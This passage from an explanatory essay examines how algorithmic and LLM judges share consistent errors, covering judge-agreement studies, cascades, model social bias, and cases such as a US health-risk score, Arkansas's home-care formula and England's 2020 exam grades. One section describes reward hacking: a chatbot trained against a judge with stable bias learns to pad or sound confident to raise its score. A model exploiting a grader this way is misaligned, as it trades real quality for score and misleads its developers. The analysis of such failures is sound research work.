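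Models also tend to be sensitive to changes in the same prompts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that when altering a prompt changed the verdict of one LLM judge from 2026, it also changed another's 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same.

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for errors shared by systems of different designs. They compared Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, with three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas an LLM judge can reason in words before it answers. The researchers used 5,003 items from nine sets of human-rated material, which they call panels. Each item consisted of one piece of work and one criterion, such as the grammar of a learner's essay.

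Seven panels used graded scales. The table shows the average agreement for each panel, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Large disagreements count more than small ones. The last column shows how well one human rater agreed with the average of the others, for panels that had separate ratings.

| Material | Models with one another | Models with human labels | One rater with the others |
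|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | .38 | .18 | .50 |
| Single dialogue turns | .57 | .39 | .36 |
| Whole dialogues | .61 | .35 | .29 |
| Assistant's replies | .66 | .31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | .70 | .46 | .39 |
| Replies using a given fact | .65 | .53 | .46 |
| Replies in a given persona | .61 | .50 | .52 |

On all seven, the models agreed more with one another than with the labels. This pattern could come from shared errors or from noisy labels alone. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, each model adds independent error with a variance of 0.5, and the labels contain random error with a variance of 2. Two models then correlate at 1/1.5, or .67, while a model and the labels correlate at 1/√(1.5 × 3), or .47.

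The human ratings were certainly noisy. On four of the six panels with separate ratings, the models matched the labels better than one rater matched the others. (That comparison slightly favours the models, since the rater's target averaged one rating fewer.)

Rao and Callison-Burch tested more directly whether models give the same wrong answer. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each graded panel, 84 in all, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on them. The judges repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. That baseline is high because it uses each judge's own rate of giving the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already allows for judges that are all a little too strict. Neither more reasoning effort nor the vendors' more expensive models made much difference.

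The Decider, which another company built on a different base model, gave a similar result. The LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

### Poor labels or missing instructions?

Calling these verdicts errors assumes that the labels were right. On the panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of these may be reasonable readings that were outvoted, so the 96.0% probably overstates how often the models share a real mistake. Bad labelling can't explain all 72 errors, though, because the raters were unanimous on the other ten.

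Alternatively, the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models. On average, Jev and the three LLM judges gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven graded panels. On the essays, 36.3% of the labels were in the top two levels, but none of these models put more than 4.2% of items there. The human raters had the original instructions and training, while the models read text that described the top level on every criterion as "native-like facility", a phrase the original marking guide uses only for the essay as a whole. A reader who took that text literally would hardly ever give a learner top marks.

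Rounding contributed too. Nearly half the essay labels fell halfway between two levels, and rounding them up raised the average label by about a quarter of a level.

The Decider complicates this explanation. It received the same text as the others, but in one of its formats it matched 51.0% of the essay labels exactly, close to the human raters' 51.4%. Jev and the LLM judges matched between 13% and 30%. Perhaps the Decider learned raters' habits from the human-labelled data in its training, but Rao and Callison-Burch leave the result unexplained. They suggest giving the models example essays for each level, or giving the models' instructions to untrained people. If those people made the same "mistakes", the instructions would be at fault.

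The distinction matters for repairs because instructions are much easier to improve than models. It matters less to a student whose essay is marked down, since every model given the same instructions is likely to mark that student down until someone fixes them.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second model

A common way to combine judges is a cascade. A cheap model produces an answer and a confidence score for every case, and cases that score below a threshold go to a more expensive model. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how many errors the two models share.

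If two models are each right on 700 of 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, the second is right on 210 of the first one's 300 mistakes, so at least one model is right on 910 cases. A perfect rule for choosing between them would raise accuracy from 70% to 91%. If the second model instead repeats 270 of the 300 mistakes, at least one is right on only 730 cases, and a perfect rule would raise accuracy to only 73%.

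A real cascade uses the first model's confidence, an imperfect guide, to decide which cases to send to the second model. It therefore keeps the first model's confident errors and wastes money on doubtful cases that both models get wrong. Compared with sending every case to the second model, it gains accuracy only when it keeps a correct answer that the second model would have gotten wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch's most accurate cascades starting with Jev kept at most 14 such answers on any graded panel.

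They replayed many cascades using the recorded verdicts. With inexpensive second models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the threshold with hindsight. With more expensive second models, the largest gain over the best single judge, inexpensive or expensive, was 1.7 points. Cascades that started with the Decider also gained little, but mainly because the Decider was already the most accurate judge on most panels. Voting among the judges did no better.

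On seven of the nine panels, a cascade starting with Jev could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. That is a good reason to use a cascade, as long as users don't treat the second model as an independent check.

### People and models on the same cases

People share errors too, so it is useful to compare models with the people they would replace. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for disability assessments in Poland. Eighteen physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia. They rated each person's level of functioning and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care.

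Out of ten cases, psychologists granted support in 5.4 on average, physicians in 3.7 and models in 3.6. The two professions gave similar ratings of functioning, so they seem to disagree about what the law means by "basic life needs". Most psychologists included emotional and social needs, while most physicians thought of eating, dressing and moving about. Nearly all the models' definitions were like the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a need to communicate, but it didn't grant support more often as a result.

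No trusted answer exists for these cases, so the study can't show whether the physicians or the psychologists were biased. A Polish board can include both professions, which gives an applicant some chance of being assessed by someone who holds the broader view. Replacing the board with one of these models would tend to favour the physicians' view without anyone having decided that it was right. The samples were small, and the models' results varied more than the physicians' did, so a different model might decide differently. Wodziński and colleagues also didn't test whether a broader definition in the instructions would change the outcome.

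Models can have biases that people in the same study do not. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave people and models the same survey experiments. In the hiring questions, the models favoured women over men, and two of them, Llama and Mistral, favoured African American applicants over white ones. The people showed neither effect.

A model can develop a new bias while it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave models a hiring game that psychologists had tried on people. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills a job, such as doctor or janitor, with a candidate from one of four made-up groups, and then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. A player who sees a member of one group, the Tufas, succeed as a doctor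 may keep hiring Tufas as doctors and never find out that the other groups are just as good.

The researchers measured how concentrated each group was in particular kinds of job, using an index that is 0 if a group's hires are spread evenly over four kinds and 2 if they are all in one. Fair random hiring scored .25 and people scored .84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and within each family the newer and larger models sorted the groups more than the older and smaller ones. Raising the temperature made no significant difference for three of the four models tested. Telling the models to aim for diversity as well as successful hires reduced the sorting most.

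The sorting differed from run to run about as much as it did from person to person, so it mostly came from early luck rather than the groups' names. Over many separate runs, this bias behaves like noise, because a different group is shut out of the good jobs each time. But an employer might use a single agent that remembers all its past hires, which amounts to one long run, and every applicant would face the same accidental stereotype.

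### Training a model against a judge

Developers also use judges to train other models, where stable errors do more damage than in marking. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to predict their preferences. A training program then adjusts a chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The reward model is a model of human raters, as Goldberg's equations were of clinicians. It averages out many of the raters' lapses but keeps whatever they consistently overvalue. Some developers now also train chatbots using LLM judges with marking guides.

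The score of an answer can be divided into three parts:

score = quality + stable error + random error

Training makes a chatbot more likely to give answers that score better than the alternatives. If the judge's random error is drawn afresh each time, it averages zero for every possible answer, so the chatbot can't exploit it to raise its average score. The noise only slows training, since it takes more scores to see which answers are better. Stable error, however, depends on features of the answer, so if the judge always overrates confident answers, the chatbot can always raise its score by sounding confident.

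Suppose a chatbot can give a concise answer worth 7 points or a padded one worth 6. One judge is unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and another has no noise but always adds 2 points for padding. If both answers are equally common, the noisy judge's mean squared error is 9 and the biased judge's is 2, so the biased judge looks more accurate. The noisy judge prefers the padded answer in 41% of single comparisons, but over thousands of them it gives the concise answer a higher average score, so training moves the chatbot towards conciseness. The biased judge always scores the padded answer 8 and the concise one 7, so training teaches the chatbot to pad.

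Noise in the original human ratings can still do harm by becoming bias. When a developer fits a reward model to a limited number of ratings, the reward model may learn some of the raters' random errors as fixed patterns. A model trained with it can then learn to exploit those errors, as it can any other consistent error.

A preference for longer answers is the best-known example of such a bias. Norman and colleagues cite work from 2023 that attributed 20–40% of the variance in judges' verdicts to length. In their own tests, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below .011 for all 21 judges. They used only one set of instructions, so the preference may persist with others, but developers seem able to largely remove a bias once they know about it. Training a chatbot on judges' verdicts will still reward it for exploiting biases that developers haven't found.

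## Why can a consistent error go unnoticed?

Noise shows up as contradictory verdicts on the same case. A system that makes the same mistake every time produces no such contradictions, so its mistakes can last for years unnoticed. Developers could reduce LLM judges' preference for long answers because researchers had noticed it.

### No disagreements to look into

When two judges disagree, a supervisor knows which cases need a closer look. Suppose two local authority assessors separately decide whether each client needs help at night, and each gets 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and are both wrong on 1%. If a supervisor resolves every disagreement correctly, only that 1% remains uncorrected.

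The authority then replaces both assessors with an algorithm that gets 5% of cases wrong. It makes half as many mistakes as either assessor, but a second run always gives the same answer as the first, so the supervisor never sees a disagreement to investigate. The share of cases with an uncorrected error rises from 1% to 5%.

Few organisations pay for two assessments of every case, and two assessors with the same misconceptions would both be wrong more than 1% of the time. But disagreements also turn up when each case has only one assessor, because a new assessor may award a client far more hours than last year's did, and somebody asks why. If a fixed formula sets the award, a client whose condition hasn't changed gets the same hours as last year, so no change in the award prompts anyone to question it.

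### Mistaking reliability for correctness

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that would repeat if someone measured the same cases again. The rest is random error, which doesn't correlate with the truth, so a judge's validity (the correlation between their judgments and the criterion) can't exceed the square root of their reliability. For example, a judge with a reliability of .49 can't have a validity above .70. A fixed formula has a reliability of 1, which removes this limit, but its validity could still be zero or negative.

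Officials don't always distinguish a consistent method from an accurate one. In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula instead of nurses' judgment to decide how much home care disabled people would get. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, the federal Medicaid agency approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool". When lawyers for the recipients later argued that the state could go back to relying on nurses, a federal official replied that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

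A formula is objective in that the award doesn't depend on which nurse visits, but the award may still be too small for the person's needs.

### Testing against labels with the same error

Developers usually test a model on cases that they kept out of its training. For each case, they compare the model's prediction with a label, which is the recorded answer. If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, they probably contain the same error:

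prediction − truth = (prediction − label) + (label − truth)

The test measures only the first bracket. The home-care assessors in the earlier example awarded 2 hours too few on average. If the authority tested a model of their average award against more of those assessors' awards, it would find no bias, even though clients would still be 2 hours short. A larger test would measure the first bracket more precisely but still not detect the shortfall.

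Labels can also be wrong because people produced them for another purpose. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of labelling material for models that detect broken rules. One rule was an office dress code that banned short skirts. In the first method, people described each photograph, and the researchers recorded a violation if the description included a short skirt. In the second, people read the dress code and judged whether the outfit broke it.

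People reported more violations when they were describing than when they were judging. MIT's *Study*, a university news article, reports an average difference between the two kinds of label of 8% for the dress code and 20% for a set of dog photographs. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* explains that models trained on the descriptions were also harsher. The researchers didn't test why people were more lenient when judging, but they suggest it is because a wrong judgment can hurt someone, while a wrong description is only a factual mistake.

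Suppose people who judge 1,000 photographs directly find 200 violations, while people who describe them report those 200 and another 80. A model that reproduces the descriptions perfectly will score 100% on a test that uses descriptions as labels, but it will also flag 80 people whom human judges would have cleared. The developer can discover this error only by collecting some direct judgments, and MIT notes that developers often reuse descriptive data for models that make judgments.

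The experiment shows only that the two kinds of label differ, not which is right. A strict employer could argue that the labels based on descriptions follow the rule as written and that the judges were too lenient. Either way, an employer who replaces human judges with such a model gets stricter enforcement, and the developer's test doesn't reveal the change.

### Small groups in a good average

As in the home-care example, large errors in a small group may hardly affect the overall average, so an ordinary test can miss them. Suppose an algorithm gives the right award to 40% of clients with a rare condition, who make up 3% of all clients, and to 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 93.35%, less than two percentage points below the 95% it would reach if it were equally accurate for both groups.

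A test on 200 randomly chosen clients would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the tester couldn't distinguish that drop from chance. The sample would include only about six people with the condition. Testing more of them separately would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of doing that and have records that show who has the condition.

### A health score that predicted costs

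American health systems offer some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to make the first selection instead of having staff search every patient's record. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. They had scores from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

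The error came from the target, the outcome the developer trained the algorithm to predict. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs in the following year. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to get, and that discrimination and distrust reduced its use. Cost nonetheless seems a reasonable stand-in for illness because sicker people generally need more treatment.

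The algorithm therefore scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Around the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score, a difference of 26.3%. They also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The industry used this kind of test when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one. The developer had also left race out of the inputs, but that did not fix an error in the target.

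To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only the outcome to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
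| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The other two columns changed much less, so a developer comparing the models on overall accuracy might have thought it didn't matter much which one the model predicted.

The study's best-known figure, an increase in the proportion of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. The researchers kept the original scores and replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The increase measures how much the original scores distorted the selection, and none of the retrained models produced a proportion close to 46.5%.

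The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Patients could hardly have found the error, because someone who never hears about a programme doesn't know that an algorithm has passed them over. The researchers found it because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with medical records showing how ill the patients were. Even afterwards, patients couldn't easily tell whether the error had affected them, because the study didn't identify the algorithm or its developer. Eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

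### Arkansas's home-care formula

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided at their discretion how many hours of help at home disabled people would get, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). From January 2016, a nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions, but a formula sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. This description comes from *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients in court.

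A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours, but it did not report the size of the cuts. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, but people with large cuts were the most likely to sue. The hardships they described included going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatment, according to Midpage.

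A cut in hours doesn't prove that the new award was wrong. State officials said nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, and the state, not the formula's designers, chose how many hours each group would get. Recipients thought the hours were too few, but that disagreement is partly about how much the state should spend.

Other errors were unrelated to spending. The company that ran the software had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. It had also used a version of the formula that left out diabetes-related problems. Brant Fries, whose organisation designed the formula, later estimated that this omission had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients. He didn't consider it an error, since New York used the same version, but he thought the version that included diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better.

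Litigation exposed these problems. At a federal trial in October 2016, Fries worked through the assessment of plaintiff Ethel Jacobs and got a different result from the state's software. The state's lawyers admitted that the wrong calculation had been used. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) says that the failures over cerebral palsy and diabetes came to light only after people had carefully examined the code and its documentation.

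Recipients had already appealed against their awards 281 times over two years, and nine of those appeals had succeeded, according to figures a state representative gave the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Thomas Nichols, a lawyer with Disability Rights Arkansas, explained that recipients could win only by showing that the state had notified them badly or that the nurse had recorded something inaccurately. An appeal could therefore correct the information that went into the formula, but it could not challenge the formula itself. A recipient whose answers the nurse had recorded perfectly would lose even if the software ignored one of them.

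Officials were no better able to find the errors. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, senior staff testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the cases, recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state hadn't projected how large the cuts would be.

The recipients won because the state gave inadequate notice, not because the formula was inaccurate. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas upheld Jacobs's claims about notice and issued a permanent injunction. In May 2018 a state court barred the department from using the formula until it was properly adopted, because the public notice had not described the change specifically enough. If the state had announced the formula correctly, these cases might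 have failed early, and the errors might have stayed in the software. The AI Now Institute expects challenges over notice to become harder as such systems become more common.

### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus. The replacement aimed to award each student the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to an interim report by the exam regulator Ofqual, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers estimated the grades and ranked their students in each subject.

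Some teachers grade more generously than others, so Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise the results. For most classes, it used the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in previous exams, to decide how many of each grade the school should get. It then gave out those grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. This overrode the teachers' estimates and removed the differences in generosity between schools.

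The error arose because a school's past results don't reliably predict how an exceptional student will do. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics student in 2020 was unlikely to get it either. The method also put quickly improving schools at a disadvantage. A file released under freedom-of-information law shows that one correspondent had warned the government about both problems and had asked what would protect students from Black and ethnic minority backgrounds and those from poor families (Schools Week's *John Dickens*, 2021).

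A-level students, who mostly take these exams at 18, received their results on 13 August. Many had lower grades than their teachers had estimated, and some lost university places. After students protested, the government abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August. Students got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that about two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result raised.

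Nobody can calculate how accurate the algorithm was in 2020, because the exams needed to check its grades never took place. The teachers' grades are a poor substitute because they were probably biased upwards. TeachingTimes reports that they averaged about half a grade higher than grades in earlier years. The algorithm may well have had a smaller average error than the teachers. But a teacher's generous grade rarely ruins a student's plans, whereas a calculated grade could deprive a strong student at a weak school of a university place through no fault of their own.

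### What people could compare

The exam problem became public within days, the Arkansas errors began to emerge after about ten months, and the health score was in use for years before the study appeared. How soon each problem was discovered depended more on whether the people affected had anything to compare their results with than on how serious the harm was.

English students could compare their results with their mock exam marks, their teachers' opinions and often a conditional university offer. They all received their results on the same morning, so they quickly learned that thousands of others had the same complaint. Recipients in Arkansas could compare their new hours with their old ones. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, though her health had not improved. But nurses reassessed people one at a time, so a cut could at first look like one nurse's decision.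 Patients with low health scores could not see their scores and had nothing to compare them with.

In both Arkansas and England, people recognised a possible error because an earlier human judgment differed from the algorithm's. Those human judgments were noisy and possibly biased, but their errors differed from the algorithm's. This comparison disappears over time, because someone who joined the Arkansas programme after the change had no nurse's award to compare with the formula's.

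Introducing a formula gradually can also hide an error. Fries recommends exempting existing recipients from a new formula, or at least adjusting their care slowly, according to the University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. That would have spared people in Arkansas a sudden loss of care. It would probably also have delayed discovery of the coding mistake, because a loss of two hours a year is much easier to overlook than a loss of 24 at once.

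People also rarely complain about errors that benefit them, so complaints are a poor way to detect those errors. England's final grades drew no comparable protests, even though they were almost certainly too high on average. Students kept the higher of two grades, and the teachers' grades were already generous.

### Are algorithms easier to audit?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. People often can't or won't give the real reason for a decision, and a court can't repeat the decision with one fact changed. An auditor can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed as often as necessary.

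Noise makes the difference larger because it hides a gap between groups, just as it hid the home-care assessors' common bias. An auditor would need about 200 assessments per group to estimate the gap between the assessors' awards to two ethnic groups with a standard error of 1 hour. If an algorithm uses ethnicity as an input, the auditor can run the same client's details twice, changing only the ethnicity, and see exactly how much it affects that client's award.

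The Arkansas case supports this argument. Fries needed only one recalculation to show that the software wasn't using the formula it was supposed to use. Officials said that nurses' awards had been open to favouritism, and recipients replied that the state had no evidence, but nobody could rerun 17 years of nurses' visits to find out who was right.

But Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these benefits "do not happen automatically". Someone outside the organisation must be able to run or inspect the algorithm, but companies often prevent this by treating it as a trade secret. The AI Now Institute reports that when Houston's schools used a private company's algorithm to evaluate teachers, the company let the teachers' expert examine it only under extreme constraints. The expert concluded that nobody could interpret it. In Idaho, families of disabled people had to sue to see the formula that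 determined their care. Eppink (2023), the lawyer who represented them, told the US Senate that the state had built the formula from corrupt data and had never validated some of its inputs. The families were still litigating more than seven years after they won in court.

For an audit, the organisation also has to keep the data and target that the developer used, every version of the software, and each person's inputs and result. Legal Aid of Arkansas says that the state admitted losing the data behind each group's number of hours, and kept no regular statistics on how many people's hours the formula had cut. An auditor with a copy of the code could still find a coding mistake, but couldn't check why one group got 30 hours instead of 40.

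Even with complete access to an algorithm, researchers need a criterion that doesn't share its error. Changing a patient's race wouldn't have changed the health score, because race wasn't an input. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a related limit in a commentary reproduced in a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A researcher can swap the name on a patient's profile to test for discrimination, but such experiments can underestimate the effect because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. To detect the error in the health scores, Obermeyer and colleagues needed diagnoses and laboratory results for comparison. Such a criterion is often hard to get, particularly when outcomes are missing for the people an algorithm rejected.

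Kleinberg and colleagues seem right about what a well-equipped auditor can discover. Consistent errors can still be easy to miss, because most organisations aren't auditing. People can notice disagreements between human judges without planning to look for them. An algorithm's errors may be much easier to measure, but only once somebody decides to measure them and has the means to do so.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

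Algorithms may help people recognise their own biases. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) asked participants how much bias had influenced a set of ratings. Participants saw more bias in ratings made by algorithms trained on their decisions than in the decisions themselves, and were more likely to correct for it in the algorithms' ratings.

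In some of the experiments, the researchers showed participants their own ratings but said that an algorithm had produced them. Participants saw more bias in the ratings than when they knew the ratings were theirs, so the difference can't have come from the ratings themselves. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, a summary by Morewedge, adds that the effect persisted when participants could earn a bonus for matching another person's view of how biased the ratings were.

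Since the ratings were identical, participants must have been too easy on themselves or too hard on the supposed algorithm. The first explanation fits better, because they saw about as much bias in algorithms trained on their decisions as in other people's decisions. This similarity also suggests that the benefit comes from judging someone or something else, and that reviewing a colleague's decisions might work as well as reviewing an algorithm's.

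An organisation could model its employees' past decisions and show them the results before automating anything. This should work best on biases people already know to look for, such as racism and sexism. Someone reading a list of health scores would have had little chance of spotting the error unless the list also showed how ill each patient was.

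## Can human reviewers or panels of models catch a shared error?

Organisations worried about hidden errors often add a second opinion from more models or from a person who checks the algorithm's output. Both can help with errors that differ from judge to judge. A shared error is harder to catch, because the extra judge may make the same mistake, or may spot it and still accept the algorithm's answer.

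### What a panel averages away

Suppose a panel of k judges scores a case and averages the scores. Each judge has a lasting error, which recurs whenever that judge sees a case of this kind, and occasion noise, which is new each time. Let the lasting errors have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two judges. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

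variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] ÷ k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

For n judges with unrelated errors, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective number of judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Arbuzov applies this to twelve judges whose training is so similar that ρ is 0.9. Together they remove lasting error only as well as 1.1 independent judges would (12 ÷ 10.9). Their occasion noise, if it is independent, falls to 1/√12, or 0.29, of one judge's. The panel's scores become much steadier but hardly less biased. Adding more judges would barely reduce the bias, because the effective number of judges can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.11 here.

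The home-care assessors in the earlier example had a common bias of −2 hours, lasting differences with a standard deviation of 6 hours, and occasion noise of 8 hours. Averaging twelve assessors with unrelated lasting errors would reduce the mean squared error from 104 to about 12 (4 + 36/12 + 64/12). If the same person had trained all twelve and ρ were 0.9, it would fall only to about 42. These twelve would still seem to agree well, because apart from occasion noise their awards would differ with a standard deviation of only about 2 hours, while their shared error would typically be almost 6 hours.

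Averaging twelve estimates doesn't reduce their shared bias of −2 hours, because all twelve contain the same error. Arbuzov cites a study in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models were about as accurate as those of 925 people, but still leaned towards yes.

The effective number is small for real LLM judges too. It was 2.18 for the nine models that Kohli (2026) tested in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and 3.51 for ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Asking one person twice also adds little. In an experiment with 428 people that Arbuzov cites, averaging two guesses from the same person was equivalent to asking 1.11 people when the guesses were made together and 1.32 when they were made three weeks apart.

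A panel can cancel a lasting error if half of its judgments contain the error in the opposite direction. Suppose an LLM judge compares answers X and Y, and X deserves to win by q points. The judge adds p points for coming first and l points for being longer, and X is the longer answer. X's lead is then:

- q + p + l when X comes first
- q − p + l when Y comes first

The average is q + l. Swapping the order cancels the preference for position but not the preference for length, because X is longer in either order. To cancel the length preference in the same way, someone would have to make Y the longer answer without changing the quality of either.

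### Teachers who left wrong marks in place

A human reviewer may not share a model's errors, but that helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the model. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers.

Each teacher saw one exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers chose at random whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

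After a harsh mark from a supposed colleague, teachers were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Attributing the mark to an AI instead increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. After a lenient mark, the AI label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of the harsh and lenient versions together did find a significant difference between them.

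The teachers were also poor at correcting marks from colleagues. The original marks were always off by 3 points. Although the list of correct answers made the right mark almost obvious, the teachers' corrected marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the version and the label.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the harsh AI mark in place because they thought the system was competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and they rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The effect also seemed larger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but some of these differences may be due to chance.

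In this vignette study, teachers responded to an invented case, and no student's grade depended on their answers. Each teacher marked a single exercise, so nobody could learn how often the AI was wrong. In schools, teachers mark under time pressure and seldom have a list of correct answers. Those conditions could make them rely on the AI more or think harder for themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a label can change how people review identical work, but the 22% shouldn't be read as an estimate for real schools.

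Reviewers also have practical reasons to let errors through. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports, and they corrected it less often when doing so took extra effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants helped by an AI that was always wrong about one kind of image misclassified 32–35% of those images, compared with 4% for people working unaided. Some of the error carried over into the next phase, where people who had used the AI misclassified 24%, those who had also received a warning 15%, and the unaided group 6%. A reviewer who works with an algorithm for months may therefore come to share its errors.

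People reviewing debt cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) relied too much on incorrect recommendations, but the differences from unaided reviewers were small. Recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) improved on an algorithm's suggestions, raising the shortlist's gender fairness score from 0.699 to 0.791, but they scored slightly higher, at 0.813, when they searched without the suggestions.

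### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Reviewers can also misjudge how much an algorithm's agreement is worth. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various medical conditions from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray. The study used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as its standard for accuracy.

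The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it gave the first a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own estimates raised this to 88%.

The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. Seeing the predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%.

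The average combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence. It suggests that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion and treated the two as independent. Underweighting alone would have reduced the benefit of the predictions without making them harmful. The harm comes from treating the two as independent when both were based on the same image.

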